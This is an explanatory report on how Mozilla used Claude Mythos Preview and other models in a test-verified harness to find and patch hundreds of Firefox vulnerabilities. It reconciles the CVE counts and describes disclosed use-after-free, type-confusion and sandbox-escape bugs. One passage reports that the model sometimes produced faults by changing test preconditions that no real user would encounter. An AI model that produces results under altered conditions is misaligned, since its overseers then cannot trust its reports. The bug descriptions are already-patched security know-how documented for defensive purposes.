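# The 271 Firefox vulnerabilities found with Claude Mythos Preview and how they were patched

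## What did Mozilla announce, and how were the flaws found?

On 21 April 2026 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox web browser, announced that its new release, Firefox 150, fixed 271 security vulnerabilities that its engineers had found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a language model from Anthropic. The announcement was a blog post, *The zero-days are numbered*, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) credits to Bobby Holley, the chief technology officer of Firefox. Mozilla's monthly totals, which Willison transcribed from a chart, add up to 258 security fixes for all of 2025, from every source and at every severity, which is fewer than the 271 in this one release.

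Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, earlier that month. The company thought the model was so capable at security work that it would be irresponsible to release it publicly before defenders could use it. According to Privacy Guides' *Mozilla Used Mythos to Fix 271 Firefox Bugs* (2026), Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, a consortium of large technology companies, to give defenders a head start. Mozilla described its own access as part of an existing collaboration with Anthropic.

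Holley's post mostly argued that cheaper discovery of flaws erodes attackers' advantage. Attackers need only one flaw, while defenders have to find them all, so as long as some flaws take months of expert work to find, an attacker who can pay for that work keeps an edge. Holley wrote that Mozilla had so far found no category or complexity of vulnerability that humans can find and the model can't. He also wrote that it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. He concluded that the defects are finite and that defenders could now hope to find them all. His only evidence was the total of 271 bugs. He didn't list any of them or give severity ratings, and he said almost nothing about how they were found.

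Mozilla supplied much of the missing detail on 7 May in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, by Brian Grinstead, Christian Holler and Frederik Braun, who work on Firefox's engineering and security. The post gives severity figures, explains how the 271 relates to the larger totals in Mozilla's security advisories, and outlines the search. Of the 271 bugs, 180 were sec-high, the top rating Mozilla gives a bug that is neither public nor known to be under attack. The engineers also opened twelve bug reports to the public, which Mozilla ordinarily keeps closed for several months after a fix to protect people who are slow to update. They tried to choose reports from a range of browser components but called the selection somewhat arbitrary, and they did not say which model had found each bug. They were more guarded than Holley about finding every bug, writing that Firefox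 still had latent bugs but that they were pleased with the trajectory.

### The browser and its sandbox

A web page is in effect a program from an untrusted source, and a browser has to run it without giving it full access to the computer. Firefox therefore splits itself into several processes, which the operating system keeps separate. According to *Process Model*, Mozilla's current developer documentation, the main division is between the parent process and the content processes. The parent process handles the browser's interface, user profiles and navigation, launches the child processes, and has the normal privileges of a program on the user's machine. Content processes load and run web pages, normally with a separate process for each site, and each runs in a sandbox that restricts what it can do. By design, any attempt to load web content in the parent process crashes the browser.

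A page still needs things from outside its sandbox, such as files or network data. The content process requests them through inter-process communication (IPC), the messages that Firefox's processes exchange, and the parent process checks each request before acting on it. Mozilla's *Security/Sandbox/Process model*, an older wiki page on the same architecture, describes these checks as a critical part of the design, because a content process that could get anything by requesting it would not be restricted at all. A flaw in the checks, or in the privileged code that reads the messages, can allow a sandbox escape, in which code confined to a content process gains the powers of the parent process.

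An attacker who wants to control the whole computer therefore generally needs at least two flaws, one to take over a content process and another to get out of it, and must also defeat the operating system's protections. In Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Grinstead said that one vulnerability, even a severe one, is not enough to hack Firefox. So any one of the 271 vulnerabilities would generally not be enough to take over a computer, but Mozilla fixes such bugs because an attacker might combine any of them with others.

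Many of the bugs stem from C++, the language in which large parts of Firefox are written. C++ leaves much of memory management to the programmer and does little to stop a program from requesting, using and releasing memory in the wrong order. Such mistakes cause memory safety bugs, which NSA's *U.S. and International Partners Issue Recommendations to Secure Software Products* (2023) defines as coding errors that let software access, write, allocate or release memory in unintended ways. In a use-after-free, for instance, the program releases a piece of memory but keeps its address, and later uses that address again, when the memory may hold something different. An attacker who can influence what the memory holds may be able to take control of the program.

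Such errors are especially common in C and C++ because neither language has built-in memory safety, as DigiconAsia's *US security agencies urge migration to memory safe programming* (2025) explains. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommends memory-safe languages in *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025). Mozilla led the development of Rust, one of the best-known of these languages. But Holley pointed out that Mozilla cannot stop everything to rewrite decades of C++, and that Rust prevents only certain classes of vulnerability, though very common ones. Bugs in the remaining old code still have to be found.

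### CVEs, advisories and support releases

Tracing the 271 flaws in public documents requires some knowledge of how Mozilla records its fixes. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability or a group of them. Mozilla lists the CVEs for a release in a Mozilla Foundation Security Advisory (MFSA), where an entry typically names the reporter, rates the impact and describes the flaw in a sentence or two.

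A single CVE can cover many bugs. For example, one CVE in Mozilla's (2026) advisory for Firefox 152.0.4, issued on 30 June, covers an unspecified number of "memory safety bugs" reported by three named people and the Mozilla Fuzzing Team. Mozilla usually recorded memory safety bugs found by its own staff in rollup CVEs like this one, so nobody could check the figure of 271 by counting CVEs. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) reported in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each such bug. They also warned against judging a product's security by its CVE count, since vendors do not have to assign CVEs to vulnerabilities they discover internally.

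The same fix may appear in several advisories because Mozilla maintains more than one version of Firefox at a time. An Extended Support Release (ESR) receives security fixes for longer than an ordinary release. It suits schools and companies that don't want new features every few weeks.

### The first attempts, and Anthropic's 112 reports

Over the previous few years, Mozilla's engineers had experimented with using models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 for static analysis, in which the model examines high-risk code and reports what looks wrong without running it. The results showed some promise, but too many were false positives for the engineers to extend the method to the whole browser. The engineers explained that producing a plausible bug report takes almost no effort, while refuting it takes an expert's time. Until a few months before, open-source projects had mostly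 regarded AI-written security reports as slop.

Anthropic's reports changed this. In late 2025 its researchers noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 had come close to solving every task in CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can reproduce known vulnerabilities, and they wanted something harder. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how they collected old Firefox CVEs and had Claude try to reproduce them. Opus 4.6, the next model, reproduced a high percentage, but the result was hard to interpret because some of the old bugs might have been in its training data. For a cleaner test, the researchers had the model search the current version of Firefox for bugs that nobody had reported yet.

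The team began with the JavaScript engine, which runs the scripts in web pages, partly because it can be analysed in isolation and partly because it constantly handles untrusted code. After twenty minutes, Opus 4.6 reported a use-after-free. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed it, and the team filed it in Bugzilla, Mozilla's issue tracker, with a proposed patch written by Claude. By the time they filed it, the model had found fifty more distinct inputs that crashed the program.

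Checking each crash by hand was impractical, so a Mozilla researcher encouraged the team to submit everything in bulk, even crashes that might have no bearing on security. The search widened to nearly 6,000 C++ files and produced 112 reports. Mozilla issued CVEs for 22 of them and rated 14 as high severity. Anthropic said those 14 were equivalent to almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities fixed in 2025. The other 90 reports were mostly crashes and logic errors without security consequences. Grinstead told Axios that Mozilla had mobilised for the influx much as it would for an incident. Most of the fixes went into Firefox 148, released on 24 February.

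Mozilla's engineers trusted these reports because they could test them. Each of the security bugs came with a minimal test case, a small input that reliably triggers the fault, and Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* calls this the critical point. Engineers began landing fixes within hours. Some of the less serious findings duplicated what Mozilla already got from fuzzing, which automatically feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. But Claude also identified classes of logic error that the fuzzers had not found, in code that Mozilla had been fuzzing for years.

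### Mozilla's harness

After fixing the first batch, Mozilla built a harness on top of its fuzzing systems. A harness is the software around a model that lets it read code, run tests and record confirmed bugs. Engineers started with small runs that used Opus 4.6 to look only for sandbox escapes. They watched in a terminal and adjusted the instructions and logic as they went. Once that worked well, they ran many jobs in parallel, each on its own temporary virtual machine and assigned to a single source file. People chose the targets, in some cases down to particular functions, with help from automated signals.

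Within a job, the model examines the code, forms a hypothesis about a bug, and must then write and run a test case. If the fault does not appear, the model revises the attempt or drops the idea. A separate check, rather than the model's opinion of its own work, determines whether the fault occurred. For memory errors, that check is AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a running program touches memory it should not. In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, Grinstead described this as a yes-or-no test in which either the tool fires or the agent goes back to work.

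This separates the harness from the GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5 trials as much as the better models do. When a model only reads code, an engineer has to check whether the bugs it reports are real. Grinstead counted fewer than 15 false positives from the harness. In most of them, the model had changed a precondition, for example by turning on a preference meant for testing, and so had produced a real fault under conditions no ordinary user would encounter. Mozilla updated the harness after such cases to prevent a repeat. The count is Mozilla's own, but with hundreds of confirmed bugs, false positives would still be a small share unless the count were far too low.

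However, the test also biases the search toward bugs that are easy to verify. Grinstead's claim of reliability depended on having a clearly defined success condition, and memory corruption provides one with almost no extra work. A faulty permission check may do harm without causing a crash, so a harness can confirm it only if someone has defined in advance what counts as a violation. If most of the findings are memory safety bugs, that is probably due in part to what the harness could verify, as well as to what was wrong with Firefox.

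A sandbox escape requires an attacker who already controls a content process. To simulate that attacker, Mozilla let the model modify Firefox's source code, as long as the modified code ran only inside the sandboxed process. Mozilla's bug bounty programme, which pays outside researchers for reports, has similar rules. The modifications served only to produce bug reports and never entered the real Firefox code. Each virtual machine worked on a local copy and could not publish changes, and Mozilla destroyed the machine once its findings were in an internal database. Fuzzers are notoriously poor at finding sandbox escapes, and Grinstead and his co-authors thought the model covered the sandbox boundary much more comprehensively.

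The model did not always succeed. In recent years, outside researchers had escaped the sandbox through prototype pollution, which is tampering with the template objects from which other JavaScript objects inherit properties. Mozilla had responded by freezing those templates in the parent process by default, instead of fixing each case separately. When the engineers audited the harness's logs, they found that the model had made many attempts of this kind and that the frozen templates had blocked them. This is useful evidence that an older design decision works against a new kind of search, and the engineers wrote that seeing it was more rewarding than fixing more bugs.

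Once a test case was confirmed, Mozilla compared the finding with known bugs to remove duplicates. Engineers then judged how serious each remaining bug was and passed it to someone who could fix it. More than 100 people contributed code. Grinstead and his co-authors expected that other projects could reuse a harness but not the pipeline around it, which depends on a project's own code, tools and procedures. Developing Mozilla's pipeline had taken a good deal of back-and-forth with the engineers who received the bugs.

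Mozilla had all of this in place before it switched to Mythos Preview. Its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026), published a week before the announcement of the 271 vulnerabilities, mentioned dozens of others that Mozilla staff had found after Anthropic's first batch and fixed in later updates. By then, switching models was trivial. In Mozilla's experience, a stronger model improves every stage, finding more potential bugs, writing better test cases to demonstrate them and explaining their causes and impact more clearly.

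Mozilla shipped 61 security fixes in February, 76 in March and 423 in April. It is unclear how much of the increase is due to Mythos Preview, because the April total includes bugs from other sources and Mozilla was improving its own technique over the same months. Its engineers credited both the more capable models and better methods of steering and scaling them. They didn't publish a comparison in which Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview searched the same files with the same harness, so there is no good way to separate the effect of the new model from that of the better methods.

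By May, Mozilla's engineers had mostly scanned existing files, and they planned to scan new patches as developers added them to the code. In November, Braun and Kerschbaumer reported that Mozilla was still using frontier language models to find and fix security bugs in Firefox.

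## How does the figure of 271 fit the advisories?

The number 271 does not appear in the security advisory for Firefox 150. When Mozilla published the advisory on 21 April, it had only 41 entries. Thirty-eight were individual CVEs, numbered CVE-2026-6746 to CVE-2026-6783, each for a single flaw with a named reporter. The other three, CVE-2026-6784, CVE-2026-6785 and CVE-2026-6786, were rollup CVEs for flaws Mozilla found itself.

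In Mozilla's (2026) advisory for Firefox 150, each rollup has a standard warning that, with enough effort, an attacker could presumably have used some of the bugs to run code. None of the rollups gives a number of bugs, so it is hard to tell whether an entry covers five flaws or a hundred.

Some readers concluded that the announcement and the advisory contradicted each other. The blog flyingpenguin argued this in *Mythos Mystery in Mozilla Numbers*, which compared the advisory with Holley's post of the same day. It found three individual CVEs credited to Claude and treated them as the only Mythos Preview findings in the advisory.

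Mozilla explained the mismatch in its May post. The three rollups in Firefox 150 contained a total of 316 bugs, including the 271. The other 45 came from the security team's other methods, which are fuzzing, manual inspection and running its harness with other models. Bugs from all these sources go into the same rollups. The engineers added that some browser makers assign no CVEs to bugs they find themselves, and presented the rollups as a more open approach.

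### Counting the bugs in the rollups

Readers can check Mozilla's explanation, at least in part. Each rollup's public record links to a list of bug numbers in Bugzilla. Most of those bug reports were not public when Mozilla released Firefox 150, but anyone can count the numbers.

The list for CVE-2026-6785 is in its official record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-6785* (2026). The list for CVE-2026-6784 is in *Mozilla -- Memory safety bugs* (2026), an entry in the FreeBSD operating system's vulnerability database, where FreeBSD's maintainers copied it. The list for CVE-2026-6786 is in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-6786* (2026), a page from a service that tracks CVE records. The result below comes from counting all three lists.

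| Rollup CVE | Affected versions of Firefox | Bugs according to Mozilla's post | Bug numbers in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-6784 | 149 | 154 | 55 |
| CVE-2026-6785 | 149, ESR 140 and ESR 115 | 55 | 154 |
| CVE-2026-6786 | 149 and ESR 140 | 107 | 107 |
| Total | | 316 | 316 |

The total is right, but Mozilla's post swaps the first two figures. The lists are better evidence than the post because they contain the bug numbers themselves. The list for CVE-2026-6785 does not appear to have changed before the post was published, since Mozilla last updated its part of that record late on 21 April, more than two weeks earlier. The swap was most likely a simple mistake.

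The slip doesn't change the figure of 271, but it would mislead anyone who used the post to work out which versions had the bugs. Mozilla sorts bugs into rollups by the versions that need the fix. By the post's figures, almost half of the 316 bugs would have affected only the current version of Firefox, but according to the lists, only 55 did. The other 261 were also in at least one support release, which is relevant to how old they were.

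This sorting also means that no rollup corresponds to Mythos Preview. Bugs found by the model and by a fuzzer go under the same CVE if they affect the same versions. The credits don't separate them either. All three rollups name Grinstead, Holler and the Mozilla Fuzzing Team among the reporters, and none mentions Claude. Since Mozilla built its harness on its fuzzing systems, a credit to the fuzzing team is weak evidence of whether a fuzzer or a language model found the bug.

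The advisory has since grown to 43 entries. One addition is CVE-2026-7321, a sandbox escape in the networking part of WebRTC, the technology for video calls in the browser. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-7321* (2026) shows that Mozilla reserved and published the identifier on 28 April, a week after the release. The other addition is CVE-2026-8091, a boundary error in audio and video playback. Its identifier dates from 7 May, according to the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-8091* (2026).

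Both added bugs were already in the list that FreeBSD copied for CVE-2026-6784, so the 316 includes them, and adding them to that total would count them twice. Mozilla probably gave them their own CVEs because it later fixed them in older versions too, while CVE-2026-6784 covers only bugs in the ordinary versions of Firefox and of Thunderbird, Mozilla's email program. Mozilla's (2026) advisory for Firefox ESR 140.10.1, the extended support release, lists both bugs, each under its own CVE.

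### The 423 fixes in April

The 271 covers one model and one release. Mozilla's larger figure of 423 covers all the security bugs it fixed in its April releases, whoever found them. Mozilla divided the 423 into three parts:

- the 271 bugs that Mythos Preview found and Firefox 150 fixed
- 41 bugs that people outside Mozilla reported
- 111 other bugs that Mozilla found internally

It then split the 111 roughly into thirds. One third were bugs that Mythos Preview found but Mozilla fixed in a release other than Firefox 150. Another third were found with other models in the same harness, and the rest with other techniques, such as fuzzing.

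Mozilla did not show which advisory entries make up these numbers, but they can be reconstructed. Besides Firefox 150, Mozilla released two smaller updates to the ordinary version of Firefox with security fixes in April. Mozilla's (2026) advisory for Firefox 149.0.2, of 7 April, lists two individual CVEs and three rollups. Mozilla's (2026) advisory for Firefox 150.0.1, of 28 April, lists one individual CVE and three rollups.

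The rollups in Firefox 149.0.2 and 150.0.1 are much smaller than those in Firefox 150. For 149.0.2, the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-5731* (2026) lists 28 bugs, FreeBSD's (2026) entry for CVE-2026-5734 lists nine, and *CVE-2026-5735* (2026), in the public database GCVE, lists two. For 150.0.1, the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-7322* (2026) lists 19, and FreeBSD's entries for CVE-2026-7323 (FreeBSD, 2026) and CVE-2026-7324 (*firefox -- Memory safety bugs*, 2026) list four each.

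| Release | Individual CVEs | Bugs in rollups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 149.0.2, 7 April | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Firefox 150, 21 April | 38 | 316 | 354 |
| Firefox 150.0.1, 28 April | 1 | 27 | 28 |
| All three | 41 | 382 | 423 |

The table leaves out the advisories for support releases, which mostly repeat the same fixes, and the two CVEs that Mozilla later split off from a rollup. Without these, there are 41 individual CVEs, which equals Mozilla's number of external reports, and 382 bugs in the rollups, which equals the sum of the 271 and the 111. This count is reconstructed from public lists, and Mozilla may have counted differently. But both numbers are unlikely to match by chance, so it is fairly safe to treat the individual CVEs as the external reports and the rollups as the internal finds.

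(It *is* a coincidence that the original Firefox 150 advisory also had 41 entries. That 41 consists of 38 individual CVEs and three rollups, whereas the 41 external reports come from three different releases.)

In the reconstruction, Firefox 150 also fixed 45 of the 111 other bugs found internally, and the two smaller updates fixed the remaining 66. Mozilla divided the 111 into thirds. If each third is about 37 bugs, then about 37 of those 66 were also found with Mythos Preview. The model would then have found roughly 308 of the bugs fixed in April, and the harness would have found about 345 with all models combined, or four-fifths of all the bugs Mozilla fixed that month.

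Some press coverage conflated these categories. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reported that AI had identified 271 of the month's 423 bugs. The AI total was higher, because 271 excludes the bugs that the harness found with other models and the Mythos Preview bugs that Mozilla fixed in a different release.

### The three CVEs credited to Anthropic

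The three CVEs that flyingpenguin noticed were found with Claude, but they are not among the 271. CVE-2026-6746 is a use-after-free in the DOM, the part of the browser that represents the contents of a web page. CVE-2026-6757 is an invalid pointer and CVE-2026-6758 is a use-after-free, both in the code for WebAssembly, a format that lets web pages run compiled programs. Mozilla credits all three to the same seven people, including Ben Asher and Lucas, "using Claude from Anthropic".

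These people work at Anthropic, so to Mozilla they are outside reporters. Mozilla explained that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had sent in the bugs a couple of months earlier, separately from the latest effort, and that each got its own CVE under the normal process for outside reports. Those bugs therefore belong to the 41 external reports. Mozilla's engineers found the 271 by running the model themselves, so these went into rollups under the engineers' names.

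The advisory's credits depend on who reported a bug, so they are a poor guide to how much a model contributed. An outside team that used Claude has three visible entries. Mozilla's staff used Claude to find about ninety times as many bugs in the same release, but the advisory doesn't mention this.

### Whether anyone can list the 271

A more serious objection is that there is no public list of the 271 vulnerabilities. Checking the claim properly would require all 271 bug numbers and a record of what found each one. Holley's post included neither, and Mozilla's May explanation provides only part of this information.

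The explanation does refute the charge that the advisory could account for only three such bugs. Firefox 150 fixed 316 internally found bugs, each with its own number. Critics could have followed the link to at least one of the lists on the day of the release, since the record for CVE-2026-6785, with its 154 bugs, dates from that day.

But the lists don't show which 271 of the 316 bugs came from Mythos Preview. Mozilla has said that 45 did not, without naming them, so both that split and the breakdown of the 271 by severity rest on Mozilla's word. The public record shows that the model found at most 316 of the bugs in those rollups, but it doesn't establish a minimum.

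The bug numbers offer some clues about the 45. Bugzilla numbers reports in filing order, and most of the 316 fall in a fairly narrow range, from about 2,022,000 to 2,030,000. A few are far lower. The report with the lowest number, 1536243, must be years older than the model, so Mythos Preview can hardly have been the first to find that bug. Of the 316, 23 have lower numbers than any of the twelve sample reports that Mozilla opened in May. If those 23 all came from other sources, they would account for about half of the 45. Fifteen of them are in CVE-2026-6784, the smallest of the three rollups and the one with the most named reporters.

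Bug numbers are only a rough guide to which bugs the model found. A low number can show that a report came before the model, but people and fuzzers were filing reports over the same weeks, so a high number does not show that the model found the bug. Mozilla also ran its harness with Opus 4.6 before it had Mythos Preview, and bug numbers do not distinguish the two models' findings.

If the 271 are all in the Firefox 150 rollups, as Mozilla's explanation implies, then at most four of the twelve sample reports can be among them. Four of the samples are in those rollups, including a 20-year-old bug in XSLT, a language for transforming documents. Another four are in the rollups for Firefox 149.0.2, including a 15-year-old bug in the code for the HTML legend element, which captions a group of form fields. The last four are in none of the April rollups, so Mozilla presumably fixed them in another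 month.

That doesn't make the samples misleading, since Mozilla offered them as examples of the fixes it had recently shipped and attributed its results to "Claude Mythos Preview and other AI models". But people who discussed the announcement could easily have taken them for a selection from the 271, and at least eight of the samples apparently don't belong to that group. The samples are good evidence that Mozilla's harness finds serious bugs, but much weaker evidence for the figure of 271.

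The gap matters very little to someone who wants to know whether Firefox 150 fixed an unusual number of bugs, because the public lists show that without reference to any model. It matters more to someone who wants to compare Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 or with fuzzing, since that comparison depends entirely on attributions that only Mozilla can make. Apart from the transposed pair, Mozilla's totals match the public lists exactly. This is some reason to think Mozilla kept careful records, but it doesn't show that the attributions within those totals are right.

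### April and the months before it

April's total of 423 was far above Mozilla's usual range. In the chart that Willison transcribed, the monthly number of security fixes in 2025 varied between 17 and 31, with an average of 21.5. January 2026 was within that range, at 25, but the number rose in February and March. April had more than five times as many fixes as March, nearly twenty times as many as an average month in 2025, and slightly more than the previous fifteen months combined, which had 420.

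The April figure includes every bug inside the rollups, as the reconstruction above confirms. If the earlier figures counted each rollup as one bug, part of the jump would come from the change in counting. Mozilla presumably counted individual bugs throughout, since the chart's title refers to bug fixes, but confirming this would mean going through the bug lists for every release since January 2025.

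According to Mozilla's breakdown, April's total would still have risen to about 115 fixes without the 308 or so bugs from Mythos Preview, more than in any earlier month in the chart. If the bugs that the harness found using other models are also excluded, about 78 remain, which came from external reports and from Mozilla's staff using older methods. That is about as many as all the fixes in March and more than three times the monthly average for 2025.

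So even the sources outside Mozilla's harness accounted for far more bugs than they had a year earlier. Mozilla reported a significant increase in external reports over the previous few months and wrote that other projects had seen the same. Some of those reporters were probably using language models too, as Anthropic's team was. The increase may also be partly because Mozilla had many people working on security fixes that month, and some of the bugs they fixed had been in Bugzilla for a long time.

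The chart also shows when Mozilla shipped fixes, which is later than when the bugs were found. One release can include fixes for several weeks of discoveries. April's total of 423 therefore reflects both a backlog that Mozilla cleared and how fast the model was finding new bugs, so it isn't a monthly rate of discovery.

### One entry for each bug

Mozilla has since stopped grouping its internal finds into rollup advisories. It was still using them on 21 July, when it released Firefox 153. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-16412* (2026) reproduces one from that release, which lists six named people and the fuzzing team as reporters. Another, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) record *CVE-2026-16360*, links to four bugs. Mozilla had changed to separate advisories by 2 November, when Braun and Kerschbaumer described the new practice.

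Braun and Kerschbaumer said Mozilla adopted the new practice in anticipation of a potential change to the CVE Numbering Rules. These rules bind CVE Numbering Authorities, the organisations that the CVE Program authorises to assign identifiers. Mozilla is one of them and assigns the CVEs for Firefox. According to the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0*, an identifier should let people be confident that they are referring to the same vulnerability. A rollup like CVE-2026-6785 makes that difficult because it covers 154 bugs, so two people who mention it may mean different flaws.

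If Mozilla had worked this way in April, Firefox 150 would have had 354 entries instead of 41, with the same fixes. Anyone who compares the number of CVEs before and after the change will therefore see a steep rise that is unrelated to how secure Firefox is. Separate entries would also have prevented most of the confusion over the 316, because readers could have counted the entries. Readers still could not have identified the 271 unless Mozilla had named the model in the credits, as it did for the three bugs that came from Anthropic.

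## What kinds of bugs did Mozilla disclose?

On 7 May, Mozilla made public twelve bug reports, a selection it called somewhat arbitrary. It hoped their depth and diversity would support its call for other projects to start using the same methods, so it had good reason to include impressive finds. The twelve show what kinds of flaws Mozilla's search could find, but they are a poor guide to how common each kind was among the 271.

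Six of the twelve flaws in the sample are in code that runs in the content process, where a malicious web page can reach it directly. Four would let an attacker who already controls a content process attack the parent process. Of the other two, one is in the code that reads replies from DNS servers, and one is in RLBox, a separate kind of sandbox that Firefox puts around some outside libraries. At least five are use-after-frees, the most common class in the sample.

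### Flaws in the content process

Most of the flaws in the content process concern object lifetime, which is how long a piece of memory has to stay in place. Firefox's C++ code constantly saves the addresses of objects that another part of the program might release. To be safe, a function has to either keep the object from being released while using it or check afterwards that the object still exists. Developers can easily miss a case where a function does neither.

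In a browser, the cause is often re-entrancy, where a function is called again, or other code interferes with it, before the first call has finished. Web pages have many opportunities to trigger this because Firefox runs their scripts at many points, such as when the user types. A script that runs in the middle of a browser function can remove page elements or change data the function was using. When the function resumes, the addresses it saved may be out of date.

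The 20-year-old bug in XSLT was a use-after-free involving key(), a function that looks up parts of a document in an index. Firefox keeps the index in a hash table, which moves its entries to a new block of memory when it outgrows the old one. The lookup code saved the address of one entry and kept using it, but a second lookup could begin before the first had finished and cause the table to move. Firefox then freed the old block while the first lookup still had an address inside it. Mozilla added that this was one of several sec-high problems it had fixed in XSLT.

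A similar mistake affected the HTML object element, which embeds outside content such as a PDF file in a page. A script can change the element's attributes, and the code that carries out the change relied on the memory it was using to remain valid until it finished. However, Firefox could enter a nested event loop during the change, which runs other waiting tasks before the current one has finished. Those tasks can include scripts from the page and garbage collection, in which Firefox automatically frees objects that the page no longer needs. The memory could therefore be freed before the change was complete.

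The colour picker had a use-after-free with the same underlying cause. A page can include a form field that opens a picker, and Firefox notifies the page when the user chooses a colour. Firefox passed on the choice through a callback, which is code that one part of a program hands to another to run later. The page's response to the notification could start a nested event loop, in which Firefox closed its connection to the picker and freed the callback while it was still running. Firefox's developers had apparently assumed that the callback would outlast the notification.

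Automated tests can't normally choose a colour because a person has to do it, so the test case for this bug modified the picker to simulate the choice. Unlike the changes that caused most of the harness's false positives, this one only replaced a click that ordinary users make.

Mozilla was less specific about the cause of the 15-year-old bug in the legend element. Its description lists some distant parts of the browser that were involved:

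- the limit on how deeply functions can call one another
- the extra properties that scripts can attach to the objects in a page
- the cycle collector, which frees groups of objects that refer to one another but that nothing else uses

The cycle collector's involvement suggests another object lifetime error, in which Firefox freed something that the code for the legend element still needed. Mozilla did not name the bug's class, but it included the bug in a rollup of memory safety bugs, which fits this explanation. If this explanation is right, the likely consequence is again memory corruption in the content process.

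The WebAssembly flaw came from an optimisation that removed too much. Firefox's just-in-time (JIT) compiler turns WebAssembly code into fast machine code while a page is running. WebAssembly programs can create structs, small records whose memory the garbage collector manages. If nothing outside a function will use a struct, the compiler can save time by working directly with the struct's values instead of building it in memory. Escape analysis is the test for whether a struct "escapes" from the function.

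An incorrect equality check in this analysis caused the compiler to miss some structs that were still in use. It then removed the instructions that set their initial contents, so other code used structs containing whatever had previously been in that memory. An attacker who could influence those leftover values might get Firefox to treat them as a reference to a real object. Security researchers call this a fake-object primitive, and Mozilla thought it could let an attacker read and write arbitrary memory, though only within the content process.

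This flaw was a regression, meaning a later code change introduced it. Mozilla links it in Bugzilla to a change made for Firefox 137. So although some of the sample bugs had been in Firefox for decades, others were fairly new.

The bug in HTML tables involved an integer limit. The rowspan attribute sets how many rows a table cell covers, and Firefox caps the number to fit the space reserved for it. In a Bugzilla discussion more than a decade ago, a Mozilla developer explained that the cap was then 8,190 because the number had only 13 bits of storage. The developer suggested taking three bits from the corresponding number for columns, which would raise the limit to about 65,535. The field in the new bug is 16 bits wide, which matches that suggestion.

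The cap was not enough because a rowspan of zero makes a cell extend to the end of its section of the table, however many rows that is. Firefox did not apply the cap to the resulting row count, which could be too large for the field. When that happens, the computer typically discards the highest digits and keeps a much smaller number. Mozilla did not describe what happened next, but in general, code that relies on a count that is too small can read or write outside the memory set aside for it.

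### Flaws across the process boundary

An attacker who has taken over a content process can send the parent process any message at any time, so the parent process can't assume that the messages follow Firefox's rules. In each of the next four flaws, code in the parent process relied on something that the attacker could change.

The IndexedDB and WebTransport bugs were race conditions, errors in which the result depends on which of two overlapping operations happens first. A program with a race condition may work correctly almost every time, but an attacker who controls the timing of one operation can try to trigger the rare failure.

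Both races also involved reference counts, which Firefox uses to decide when it can free an object. Each part of the program that needs the object adds one to the object's count and subtracts one when it has finished. Firefox frees the object when the count reaches zero, so if the count is too low, the object will be freed while something still needs it.

IndexedDB is a database that lets websites store data on the user's computer, and part of the code that manages it runs in the parent process. A compromised content process could use a race in the timing of its messages to manipulate that code's reference counts, which caused a use-after-free in the parent process and potentially allowed a sandbox escape. Mozilla said the test case exploited the race reliably.

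WebTransport lets a page exchange data with a server over a fast, long-lived connection. The page can supply a list of hashes, or short fingerprints, that identify the server certificates it will accept. The parent process copied this list while setting up the connection, but a compromised content process could cause Firefox to free some of the entries before the copying finished. The parent process would then use the freed memory.

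The next sandbox escape involved data rather than timing, specifically NaN ("not a number"), a special value that computers produce for calculations such as zero divided by zero. Firefox's JavaScript engine stores each value in 64 bits. In the standard format for numbers, a huge number of bit patterns all mean NaN. The engine doesn't need most of them, so it uses many of the spare patterns for other kinds of values, including pointers, which are the addresses of objects in memory.

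This technique, called NaN-boxing, is efficient, and it is safe as long as no real NaN uses a pattern reserved for something else. The developers of the message code had overlooked that a number from another process might use one of these patterns, and the parent process accepted such a number without converting it to an ordinary NaN. A compromised content process could therefore send a number that the parent process would treat as a pointer to an object at an address the attacker chose. This is a type confusion, in which a program treats one type of data as another. It provides a fake-object primitive like the one from the WebAssembly flaw, but in the parent process, where it could lead to a sandbox escape.

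The flaw came from a project to make this boundary safer. Firefox's processes can send each other JavaScript values, and most of the parent process's code for receiving them was not designed to handle malicious messages. Mozilla noted in *Type checking for JS IPC messages*, a Bugzilla entry that tracks the project, that this can sometimes allow a sandbox escape. Two related exploits at the Pwn2Own hacking contest had used this weakness. Most of these messages are quite simple, so it should be possible to check that each one contains the types of data the recipient expects.

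As part of this work, Mozilla replaced the serializer, the code that converts JavaScript values into a form that one process can send to another. McCreight (2025) told other Firefox developers in *New serializer for child-to-parent JS actor messages* that the new code was on and should behave like the old code except in some corner cases. Mozilla's tracking fields list the NaN flaw as a regression from that change. Type checking alone would probably not have prevented the flaw, because the malicious value was a valid number under the standard format and would have passed a check for numbers.

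The last of the four, the wallpaper flaw, did not corrupt memory by itself. Firefox lets users choose their own picture as the new-tab background, and Mozilla's *Save custom wallpaper to user profile* shows that Firefox 138 began saving these pictures with the user's other data. The parent process decoded the pictures, and a compromised content process could send it any image, not just one the user had chosen.

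Image decoders are complicated, and a malicious image can exploit a bug in one. If Firefox decodes the image in a content process, the attacker gains control only of that restricted process. A similar bug in the parent process would let the attacker escape the sandbox. Mozilla called the decoder bug hypothetical, so the report did not demonstrate a complete escape, only a route that would become dangerous if anyone found such a bug.

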